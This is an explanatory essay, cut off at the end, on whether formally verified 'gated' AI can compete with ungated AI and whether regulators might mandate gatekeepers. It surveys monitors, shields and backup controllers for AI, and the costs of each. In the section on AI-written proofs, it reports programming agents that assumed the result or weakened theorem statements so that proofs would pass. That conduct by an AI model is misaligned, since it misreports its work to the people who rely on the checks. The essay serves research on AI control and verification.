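# Can formally gated AI compete, and would regulators make the gate compulsory?

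## What gated AI is, and the two outcomes in dispute

Gated AI is an AI system whose actions, or whose whole policy (the rule it uses to choose actions), must pass formal verification before taking effect. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a machine can check, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The gatekeeper is the software that builds or checks the proof and blocks anything it cannot verify. An ungated AI system may act without this check, even if its developer has used other safety training or testing.

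Developers of advanced AI systems mostly rely on that other testing. They put a sample of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or ask skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) objected that a clean result on a finite sample gives very little confidence about prompts outside it. A gate would replace the sample with a statement about every situation in a defined class.

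The programme, first directed by David Dalrymple, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and uncertain research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in May 2024, then set out the general theory. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee: a world model, which mathematically describes the environment the system acts in; a safety specification, which states precisely what must not happen; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification should encode the risks that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and err towards caution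 wherever it approximates.

### A gatekeeper on the electricity grid

A grid has to keep generation and consumption nearly equal from second to second. When consumption exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz in Britain, starts to fall, and if it falls far enough, automatic relays disconnect customers. Human operators balance the grid today with support from automated systems that follow pre-programmed rules, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3 at £7 billion. Suppose an AI system takes over part of this work and tells power stations how much to generate and batteries when to charge. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding* (2025) reports that an Oxford team has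 ARIA money for similar research, to develop safety specifications and software for AI that coordinates flexible electricity supply and demand.

Suppose the AI system proposes letting a gas plant shut down for the next half hour and covering its output from batteries. The gatekeeper uses the world model to work out what would happen to the grid's frequency, including if a large power station failed ten minutes later. Grid engineers already have models like this. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, defended one in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) as a simulation grounded in established power-system theory. But physics covers only part of the problem, because the grid also depends on people switching on ovens and plugging in cars, and nobody has an exact law for their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving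 the model a set of possible human behaviours instead of a single forecast, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set.

A proof about the model applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in any one step, a policy proven to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, that minimum is about 99.6 per cent after an hour and about 92 per cent after a day. They therefore suggest that operators deploy an AI system for a limited period and verify it again before the period ends.

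The safety specification also has a counterpart in current practice. Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator, explains that Britain's grid standard lists "secured events" that might occur and sets limits on their effects, such as a minimum and a maximum frequency. NESO must change the state of the system if one of those events would breach a limit. The standard began to account for probability after an incident on 9 August 2019 that affected over one million customers. Since then NESO has had to publish a yearly report on frequency risk. National Grid ESO's *Frequency Risk and Control* describes this report as an assessment of the size, duration and likelihood of frequency deviations, and of the cost of securing the system against them.

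Setting those limits means deciding how much to spend on reducing risk. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) records that the 2023 report recommended lowering the system's minimum inertia (the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency) from 140 to 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds, and that the 2025 report recommended lowering it to 102 to save money. Ofgem asked for more evidence on the second reduction and approved it only in May 2026, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*. Operators in continental Europe instead limit the time frequency spends outside its standard range to 15,000 minutes a year; ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 13,922 minutes for 2025. A gatekeeper would need a similarly precise limit for the AI system itself. As an illustration, suppose the probability that the AI system's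 actions bring the frequency below 49 hertz must not exceed one in 100,000.

In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action, and a world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies within a permissible set. On the grid, ψ could be the highest probability under the model that the frequency drops below 49 hertz, and the permissible set would run from 0 to 0.00001.

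What the gatekeeper demands as evidence is a proof certificate, a finite object that a machine can check. Barrier certificates, one of the kinds that Dalrymple lists, show how so small an object can cover so many possible futures. In a probabilistic version, the certificate is a function B that assigns a number, zero or larger, to each state of the modelled grid, and it must meet three conditions:

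- B is at least 1 in every state with a frequency below 49 hertz.
- While the AI system is in control, the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, however the modelled consumers behave.
- B is at most 0.00001 in the state from which the grid starts.

Together, the three conditions establish the limit, because a quantity that starts at 0.00001, cannot go below zero and does not rise on average can reach 1 in at most one run out of 100,000.

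Finding such a function may take an enormous search, but confirming that it meets the conditions takes much less effort, which is why the scheme can use AI that nobody trusts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for research proposals, describes a highly advanced AI system that is unsafe to deploy directly and therefore works in a secure box, where it produces both the solution and the certificate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the checker outside the box can be just a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but they don't have to examine the AI system's reasoning.

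Some schemes in this family don't require a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read, and they hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which the barrier certificate supplies. ARIA's programme was somewhat more lenient. In a revision of his thesis, Dalrymple also accepted level 7, where the verifier searches for the worst cases and its estimate is guaranteed to approach the correct value only as computing time grows without limit.

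If the search ends without a certificate, the gatekeeper blocks the action. The proposal may be dangerous, but it may also be safe. The search may have run out of time before finding a proof, or there may be no proof because the world model is so conservative that it includes disasters that could never happen. A false rejection is a safe and useful action blocked for either reason. If time allows, the AI system can try again, using the counterexample or informative error message that Dalrymple wanted the checking software to return with each failed proof.

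A grid cannot wait for long, and switching the controller off would be dangerous, so a backup policy takes over. The backup has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations but, as ARIA concedes, performs worse at the task. In the example, it might keep the gas plant running and hold extra reserve, so customers would keep their power but pay more for it.

### One proof for the policy, or a check on every action

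The gatekeeper can check the controller before deployment or during operation. Before deployment, it would have to prove that the controller acts acceptably in every state of the grid that the world model allows. The developer needs that proof only once, however many decisions the controller makes, and the controller then runs at its normal speed. But the number of states multiplies with every power station, line and battery in the model, and Dalrymple warned that covering all possible cases can require exponential computation. Retraining the controller also produces a different policy, which the old proof does not cover.

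Checking each action as the AI system proposes it gives the gatekeeper a much smaller question to answer, because it starts from the grid's current state and considers only, say, the next half hour. However, it must repeat the check for every decision and finish before the action is due. A controller that decides every five minutes would need more than 105,000 clearances a year. Policy-level checking therefore puts the burden before launch, when a failed proof delays the whole product, while action-level checking adds computing time, delay and false rejections for as long as the system runs.

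Dalrymple and colleagues count both methods as guaranteed safe AI, and engineers can combine them. A controller with a proof for its whole policy still benefits from a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the world model, because the proof gives little assurance once the real grid departs from that model. The current version of ARIA's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, describes a system that combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the three together.

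### Two objections about competitiveness

When Dalrymple drafted the programme, he gave each of its three branches a sceptical claim to refute. One was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The other two concern competition with ungated AI, and they are still in dispute, although his plan to refute them has ended.

Dalrymple had in mind a sceptic who objects that, even if people can write the specification, "it wouldn't be economically competitive" to train an AI system that provably satisfies it. ARIA's machine-learning branch was meant to answer this objection by testing, in simulation, a learned controller for some complex and important system. The controller would need verified limits on its risk and would also have to beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience to adverse events. ARIA later specified the kind of rival it meant, which was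 language models run in a loop as agents. The agency dropped the funding for this branch in 2025, before choosing a recipient for the main grant. Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

The remaining objection is that developers could train such systems but customers would ignore them, since "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". No simulation can refute this prediction. Dalrymple asked for an organisation that maintains a gated system in production, because a system's safety does not matter unless people accept the system as a substitute for less safe ones.

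Either objection could hold without the other. A gated grid controller might cost no more than an ungated one and still not sell, if NESO's engineers would have to learn a new modelling language and reopen the specification with Ofgem to use it. An expensive one might sell well if the operator is unwilling to risk using an unproven system on the grid. Training costs and benchmark scores therefore help to assess the first objection but leave the second largely unresolved. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues forecast that guaranteed safe AI would remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees, but they presented the whole approach as a research agenda with serious technical problems still to solve.

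### A safeguard for a few markets, or a requirement on everyone

ARIA's first thesis contains both of the outcomes now in dispute. The nearer goal was a demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple looked for domains that science understands in principle, whose behaviour is predictable, and where AI is kept out because it is unreliable. If gating stays within such domains, it becomes a specialised product. NESO might run a gated controller because a blackout is so costly, while the energy traders, the supplier's customer-service chatbot and the app that charges a household's battery stay ungated. A firm that found its gatekeeper too slow could remove it, and only its customers could hold it to account.

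The larger goal was for the gate to apply to everyone. Dalrymple wrote of a global assurance mechanism that would let many parties verify certificates from each other's AI systems and so confirm compliance with internationally agreed norms. Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, describes the original aim as a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and now thinks such a consensus is less likely to come in time. On the grid, a universal requirement would apply to every AI system that can move power, including NESO's controller, the trading software, the fleet of household batteries and the data centre that shifts its computing to windy nights. Some authority would have to maintain the official world model, set the permitted probability and cut off any system without a valid certificate. Passing the gate would then amount to getting a licence, because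 operating a system that hadn't passed would be unlawful. The same rule would apply to AI systems unrelated to electricity, such as those that write software or design molecules.

A mandate, meaning a legal duty to use a gatekeeper, could also cover only one sector. Ofgem might require certificates for any system that controls the grid, and other regulators might not follow. The requirement would then be universal among makers of grid controllers, but gated AI would still be confined to a few markets in the wider economy.

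## What checking costs while the system runs

When a gated AI system is running, the gate causes delays and false rejections. The operator bears the full loss from both, while part of the harm the gate prevents would have fallen on other people. A gate can therefore benefit society and still lose money for the firm that installs it.

### Why finding a proof takes longer than checking one

A proof certificate is like the factors of a number, which are easier to check than to find. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that 8,051 is not prime, but someone without those factors has to try the primes in turn up to 83, the twenty-third. The search for a certificate, however, may never end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares a certificate to a receipt, "quick to check, possibly endless to find".

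Verification can be slow even for small systems. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) tested whether language models can write small controllers that meet formal requirements. The researchers gave nuXmv, a standard verification program, ten minutes to check each of 41 of the resulting candidates, and it ran out of time on all of them.

Sampling, a common substitute for proof, also takes a lot of computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that a controller would need to simulate about 46,000 outcomes for a single step to establish with 99 per cent confidence that the step is safe with probability at least 0.9999.

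Designers can do the slow part of checking in advance. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software computes the risk of every action in every state of a small simulated world before training begins. While the AI system runs, the check only has to look up which actions the resulting table allows. This works when the world has few enough states to list. An electricity grid has far too many, so a gatekeeper there would have to search for at least some proofs during operation, and would sometimes fail to find one in time.

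### What the backup controller has to guarantee

The gatekeeper therefore needs a deadline, after which the backup controller takes over. The backup must be able to keep the system safe whatever state the AI has left it in. Before approving the shutdown of a gas plant, for example, the gatekeeper has to confirm that the backup could still hold the grid's frequency within its limits afterwards. If it makes this check before every approval, the backup can always keep the grid safe when a proof doesn't arrive in time.

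The harm from a false rejection depends on what the backup does. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two designs in a simulated grid with an obstacle. A basic shield, which replaced each unsafe move with "stop", left the agent stuck indefinitely. With a shield that looked several steps ahead, the agent found a way round, but each extra step added computation to every decision. Stopping was the better choice in another scenario, where the obstacle was a door that could open.

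### A simple account of when the gate pays

Let v be the value of an action, t the time it takes, and c the time the gatekeeper needs to check it. Let r be the false rejection rate, p the probability that an unchecked action causes harm, and L the part of the resulting loss that the operator bears. The two systems then earn, per second:

- ungated: (v − pL)/t
- gated: (1 − r)v/(t + c)

The account assumes that the gate stops all harm, and that a rejected action earns nothing but takes as long as any other.

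Suppose an action is worth £1 and takes 10 seconds, the check takes half a second, and the gatekeeper wrongly rejects 3 per cent of actions. One unchecked action in 10,000 causes a loss of £1,000. The gated system earns slightly more than the ungated one if the operator bears the whole loss, but less if the operator bears only a tenth of it. If each action takes a millisecond, the same half-second check makes the gated system about 500 times slower, and it earns far less in either case.

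| Duration of an action | Share of the loss the operator bears | Gated, £ per second | Ungated, £ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | all | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| 10 seconds | one tenth | 0.092 | 0.099 |
| 1 millisecond | all | 1.94 | 900 |
| 1 millisecond | one tenth | 1.94 | 990 |

By the two formulas, the gated system earns more when (1 − r)/(1 − pL/v) is greater than 1 + c/t. If the operator bears the full loss, the left side is 0.97/0.90, or about 1.078, so the check can take up to 7.8 per cent of the action's time. That allows 0.78 seconds for a ten-second action and 78 microseconds for a one-millisecond action. To check that quickly, the operator would need a table computed in advance or one proof for the whole policy.

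If the operator bears a tenth of the loss, the left side falls to 0.97/0.99, which is below 1. Even an instant check would then lose the operator money, because false rejections cost 3 per cent of the value and the harm costs the operator only 1 per cent. The other nine-tenths of the loss falls on others. When that is included, the ungated system produces £0.090 a second and the gated one £0.092, so the operator has a reason to remove a gate that is better for society overall.

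The comparison changes if a market pays only whoever acts first, as parts of share trading do. An ungated system that needs 10 seconds then beats a gated one that needs 10.5 seconds to every opportunity, and the gated system earns nothing. Eliminating false rejections wouldn't help, and neither would cutting the check to a microsecond if the two systems were otherwise equally fast. The ungated system keeps competing as long as its expected loss per action stays below the prize.

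### Measured delay for language-model agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these quantities for agents, which are language models that use software tools, for example to run commands or change a customer's booking. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a model usually takes 2 to 10 seconds per turn, so ten seconds is a reasonable length for an agent's action.

Fixed rules add little running time. *ActPlane* enforces them inside the operating system. With 32 rules active, replaying a recorded session of 68 agent actions took 1.9 per cent longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly starts processes and reads files, took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 per cent. No rule blocked anything in these runs, so the figures measure only the delay to permitted actions.

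Asking a second language model to judge the action takes much longer. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested this on agents that repair software. The judging model made 7.8 decisions per task on average, which raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38 per cent. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and took 356 per cent longer than an unsupervised agent. The rule-based system in the same comparison added very little time.

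Under the simple account, an 80 per cent delay is worthwhile only if expected harm exceeds 44 per cent of an action's value, even with no false rejections. A 1.9 per cent delay is worthwhile if expected harm exceeds about 1.9 per cent. A check by a second model isn't formal verification either, so a gate built from fixed rules can be both stricter and faster than the informal safeguards it competes with.

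Proving a whole plan before acting on it takes more work than applying rules to each step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent first writes its plan as a flowchart. Dafny, an automated verifier, then checks every path through the flowchart against formal rules, such as a ban on cancelling a reservation before confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. If the check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to eight chances to repair the plan. Once the plan starts, a monitor compares each proposed action with the record of earlier ones, which doesn't require a solver.

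The researchers ran this system with four language models on 207 tasks. In the airline tasks, planning a typical turn took 0.5 seconds with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6, while carrying out the plan took 0.9 and 1.6 seconds. The slowest 1 per cent of turns needed about eight seconds of planning with either model. Because the agent made a new plan at each turn, an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. In another set of tasks, which needed only one plan each, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because planning eliminated many wasted steps.

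Dafny had ten seconds for each state in a plan, and proofs sometimes failed. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts. When no plan passes, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor, which checks each action, to block forbidden ones.

Writing new rules for every task can take longer than any check. *Sapien* (2026) tested a system that generates a detailed policy before each task begins. Generating the policy took 148 seconds on average with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 28 seconds for a plain list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of shorter tasks, policy generation took up most of the running time.

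### False rejections and completed tasks

The clearest evidence on rejected actions comes from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that their checking program applies such rules correctly. The program then checked every action that five Qwen models proposed in 278 simulated customer-service tasks. The models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the gate, 68.9 per cent when it refused actions without explanation, and 70.9 per cent when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between the last result and the ungated one could be due to chance. Retail tasks accounted for the loss, while success in airline and telecom tasks rose slightly.

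The gate stopped 1,702 actions. Of these, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy, so they were false rejections by the benchmark's standard. They make up about 2 per cent of the checking program's 7,720 decisions, close to the 3 per cent in the worked example. A fault in how the software handled prices caused another 72 stops.

Without the gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The gate therefore prevented violations in about 2 per cent of runs and, with hints, lowered task success by 1.8 percentage points. Ignoring delay, these effects cancel out if each run with a violation loses the operator about nine-tenths of the value of a completed task. A wrongly issued refund could easily cost more than that.

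The permissions an operator grants can matter far more than the quality of the checker. Sankar and colleagues also ran the system on a security benchmark in which attackers try to trick the agent. They let the agent read customer data but not make any changes. The share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require a change, success was 75.1 per cent without the gate and 75.3 per cent with it.

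This test also shows that a gate on actions doesn't stop all harm. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate didn't let through any action that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent told the customer, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, because the gate doesn't check text.

Incomplete knowledge causes some false rejections. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran a verifier on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. It caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands but also rejected 10 per cent of the valid ones. Checks on syntax and on whether the program existed caught half of all errors without rejecting any valid commands. Every false rejection came from the check on command options, which relied on help texts that leave some options out. A gatekeeper with an incomplete world model would make the same kind of mistake.

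Exact rules did better than model judgement in *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative customers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, rules the researchers derived by hand from the policy blocked no legitimate actions, while two checkers based on language models blocked 4.3 and 8.2 per cent. However, the rules made only three blocks in total, so the result is weak evidence about harder policies.

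Agents can often recover from a refusal. *Sapien* blocked 2.16 actions per task in its longer benchmark, and the agent resolved 84 per cent of these within one retry. *AgentLTL* (2026), which blocks an action and sends the agent a warning, typically added about six tool calls per run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten with Gemma-4-26B. A false rejection in these systems more often delays the agent than loses the action's whole value, so the simple account overstates r and understates c.

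Software might also find the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues took recorded refusals and searched for a small edit that would make the action acceptable and still preserve what the user wanted. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, the search found a proven correction for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

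He and colleagues report that a gate can even raise performance. With Claude Opus 4.6, their system completed 88 per cent of airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56 per cent for the best rival safeguard. In retail it completed 90.4 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best rival and 46.5 per cent with no safeguard. The agent without safeguards often collected all the information it needed but then handed the customer to a human, whereas the verified plan specified which action to take.

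The comparison behind these gains favours the gate, because it counted a task as a success only if the agent broke none of the rules the gate enforces. If violations are ignored, the ungated Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of 43 file and document tasks, and the gated one completed 18.6 per cent. A customer unharmed by the violations would prefer the ungated agent. The advantage also shrank in a repeat test with GPT-5.4-mini, where the gated system had three planning retries instead of eight. Over five runs, that system averaged 50.8 per cent on the airline tasks, against 48.0 per cent for a rule-based monitor, and the margins of error overlapped.

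A solver can also run at every step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that translates rules about the order of actions into logic and queries a solver as the agent works. Agents built on commercial models followed the rules 80.56 per cent of the time without safeguards and 100 per cent of the time with the solver.

### Shields in control systems

Control engineers have used such gates for longer. They call them shields, meaning software that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one before a machine carries it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) measures both drawbacks of running a shield, scoring each one on the share of actions it allows and the time it needs to check a million actions.

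The delay is usually modest. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) turns a safety proof into two small programs, one to test a proposed action and one to supply a fallback. The method could achieve zero crashes. Shielding took up less than 15 per cent of training time in every case study, even though the software was unoptimised Python. Most of the added time went on estimating the state of the environment from measurements.

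False rejections vary much more. In one *Learning When to Act* (2026) test, a learned controller had to balance a pendulum and could choose how hard to push but not when to make its next decision. The shield overrode it on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the result was no better than a standard textbook controller. An operator who pays for advanced AI gains very little if the backup acts four times out of five. When the controllers could also learn the timing, those without a shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as those with one.

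The difference suggests that an AI system should train with the gate it will later work under. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that trained with a shield reached a high score early, because it didn't have to discover every danger by trial and error. All of these experiments ran in small simulated worlds, though, where researchers can model the danger accurately.

### Whether better engineering could remove both costs

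Faster computers and better rules should reduce delay and false rejections, but they cannot eliminate both for every kind of program. Pérez-Acle, at Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, proved this in a preprint about an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but it clears a program only if it finds a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

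One of the rules is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Suppose a program runs a calculation and opens the safe only if the calculation ends. The program is safe exactly when the calculation never ends. A set of rules that could certify every safe program would therefore identify every calculation that never ends, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see the safe open.

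Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody knows to be safe or unsafe. It tests the even numbers from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove it since 1742.

The theorem also indicates that such gaps occur in programs only a fixed number of bits longer than the checking software. For any sound rulebook, meaning one that never clears an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for its own safety certificate under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so a sound rulebook cannot certify the program. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays closed, and the gatekeeper never clears a program that is in fact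 safe. Adding rules to cover this program produces a larger rulebook that has another gap of the same kind.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer every question by running the program for the permitted number of steps and watching what it does. It cannot always answer much sooner, because a program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Any verdict on such a program that arrives well before the limit will be wrong. A gatekeeper that is always correct must therefore use nearly all the permitted time on some programs. For these, c in the simple account approaches t, and checking roughly doubles the time an action takes. The gatekeeper can reduce this delay by rejecting difficult programs without judging them, but some of those programs will be safe.

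To find out how often this happens, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still closed. With a limit of eight steps, the test wrongly permitted 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. With 64 steps it missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none. Pérez-Acle also tested seven time-saving checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, and all seven were wrong at every limit from 8 to 1,024 steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

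Programs written by an AI system are not random, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that the simulations predict how deployed agents behave. An untrusted AI system could deliberately write programs that no gatekeeper can clear. But an operator would lose nothing by blocking the ones in the proofs, because they do no useful work. Simplistic rules are more likely to cause commercial losses. In an exhaustive test of small finite systems, a rule that admitted only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but 47.3 per cent of those with five.

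A gatekeeper can still offer a useful guarantee, because it doesn't have to assess every possible program. It only needs a list it can check that contains every program the operator has specified and no unsafe ones. The list can omit other safe programs without affecting the business. Pérez-Acle gives the Linux kernel as an existing example. It runs an extension only if a built-in verifier can prove the extension safe. He and his colleagues similarly reject any plan that contains a loop, which leaves a limited number of paths for Dafny to check.

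Pérez-Acle also advises rule-writers to require something visible, such as a signed statement before the program acts, since a finite record can prove that this happened but not that a program will never do something. The requirement helps only if the visible step prevents the harm. The proofs do not establish that it does, because opening the safe is a defined operation and real-world harm rarely has so exact a definition. An operator that wants few false rejections has to work out in advance which actions it will need and describe them in terms the gatekeeper can recognise.

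## What it costs to build the model, the specification and the proof

Describing those actions is part of the fixed cost of gating, which the developer pays before the system does any work. Someone has to build a world model, write a safety specification and prove either that the controller's whole policy is acceptable or, if the gate checks single actions, that the checker and the backup controller work. Verified software is a useful comparison because engineers have proved real programs correct and recorded how long it took.

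### Two projects from before AI-written proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which it verified 7,500. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools.

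Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. They put the proof at 480,000 lines. The finished kernel needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for an unverified rival, so most of the burden of verification came before anyone used the system.

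The amount of code doesn't determine the effort. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it needed so much less work than a verified kernel. A compiler's specification is short, because the translated program only has to behave like the original, whereas nobody can describe a correct kernel so briefly. A compiler also works in separate stages, which engineers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend on each other. A grid gatekeeper would resemble a kernel in both respects, since every power station and battery affects the same frequency.

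HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether such proofs keep attackers out of vehicles. Professional hackers first attacked the original vehicles and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced much of its software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The hackers had six weeks and the full source code but could not break into the new version.

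In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate the critical software on the quadcopter from an ordinary Linux system, and engineers at Boeing did the same on a full-size helicopter. They gave the hackers complete control of the Linux part. An attack during a quadcopter flight destroyed a camera application but did not affect the flight controls. A verified component can therefore protect a mostly unverified system, as a gatekeeper is supposed to do.

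The tests excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly. The first verified quadcopter had only about 80 per cent of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. Fisher and colleagues regard missing features as another form of delay.

### The price of an AI-written proof

AI has made the proof itself much cheaper. Researchers measure this by asking a model to prove a precise statement about a program and checking the proof with software. The software rejects faulty proofs, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

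Success rates rose first on short programs. DafnyBench tests whether a model can supply enough of the missing hints for Dafny to verify each of 782 programs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68 per cent when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The best model in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reached 89 per cent. Models did much worse on that study's main test, which asked them to write both the program and the proof. In Lean, they succeeded only 27 per cent of the time.

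*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that proofs about working software also depend on definitions and earlier results in many other files, which DafnyBench leaves out. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used a much harder test, made up of lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. A single lemma can take an expert days to prove. The researchers gave the lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, which had up to thirty attempts at each and saw the checker's error messages after every failure.

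The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's core modules and another 217 about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. Earlier systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in easier collections. But human proofs of the Iris lemmas are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports the cost of proving 100 of a benchmark's 500 theorems, with the 100 taken from 11 software projects. At its low-effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 of them for a total of $69 with OpenAI's standard programming agent, and all 100 for $62 with extra search tools and an automated reviewer. Claude Opus 5 proved 99 or 100 for between $101 and $135. Twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 proofs failed a stricter rule that bans unproved assumptions and calculations outside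 the checker's trusted core.

Average prices hide large differences in cost between proofs. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports a mean of $0.36 per statement for one set of C programs and $1.03 for another, excluding preparatory work. The medians were $0.07 and $0.37, so a minority of difficult statements accounted for much of the cost. The average statement took about 165 seconds.

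Whole software projects are still much harder than single theorems. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which unfinished step to work on and how much to spend on it. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the system proved every problem in two sets of single functions, at an average cost of $0.62 per problem in one set and $1.30 in the other. In the 43 tasks of another benchmark, Vero, the statements to prove are spread across a project and share definitions and helper lemmas. Ordinary programming agents solved at most three of these tasks, and the researchers' system solved at most 26. Lwin's agents probably did better because they had to prove only one theorem at a time.

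At $1 each, 10,000 proofs would cost $10,000, which is very little compared with the 11 person-years spent on seL4. But that price applies only if someone has already divided the problem into 10,000 suitable statements, as the seL4 team had to do for itself. Even with the statements supplied, AI doesn't always prove them. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small model, which organisations can run on their own computers, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems.

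AI-written proofs also create a new checking cost. Yao and colleagues found that programming agents sometimes assumed the result or weakened the statement instead of solving a hard problem. A model could redefine "greatest element" to mean any element of a set, and the theorem would look the same but be much weaker. Lwin's system checks for such changes, then starts a fresh AI session to review the proof without seeing how the first session reached it. On 672 mathematics competition problems, the review accounted for $1.20 of the average cost of $4.72 per proof.

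### Writing the right specification

These tests all start from a finished statement. Yao and colleagues, for example, did not include writing specifications in either the task or the price. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that this work will determine whether AI makes software more reliable.

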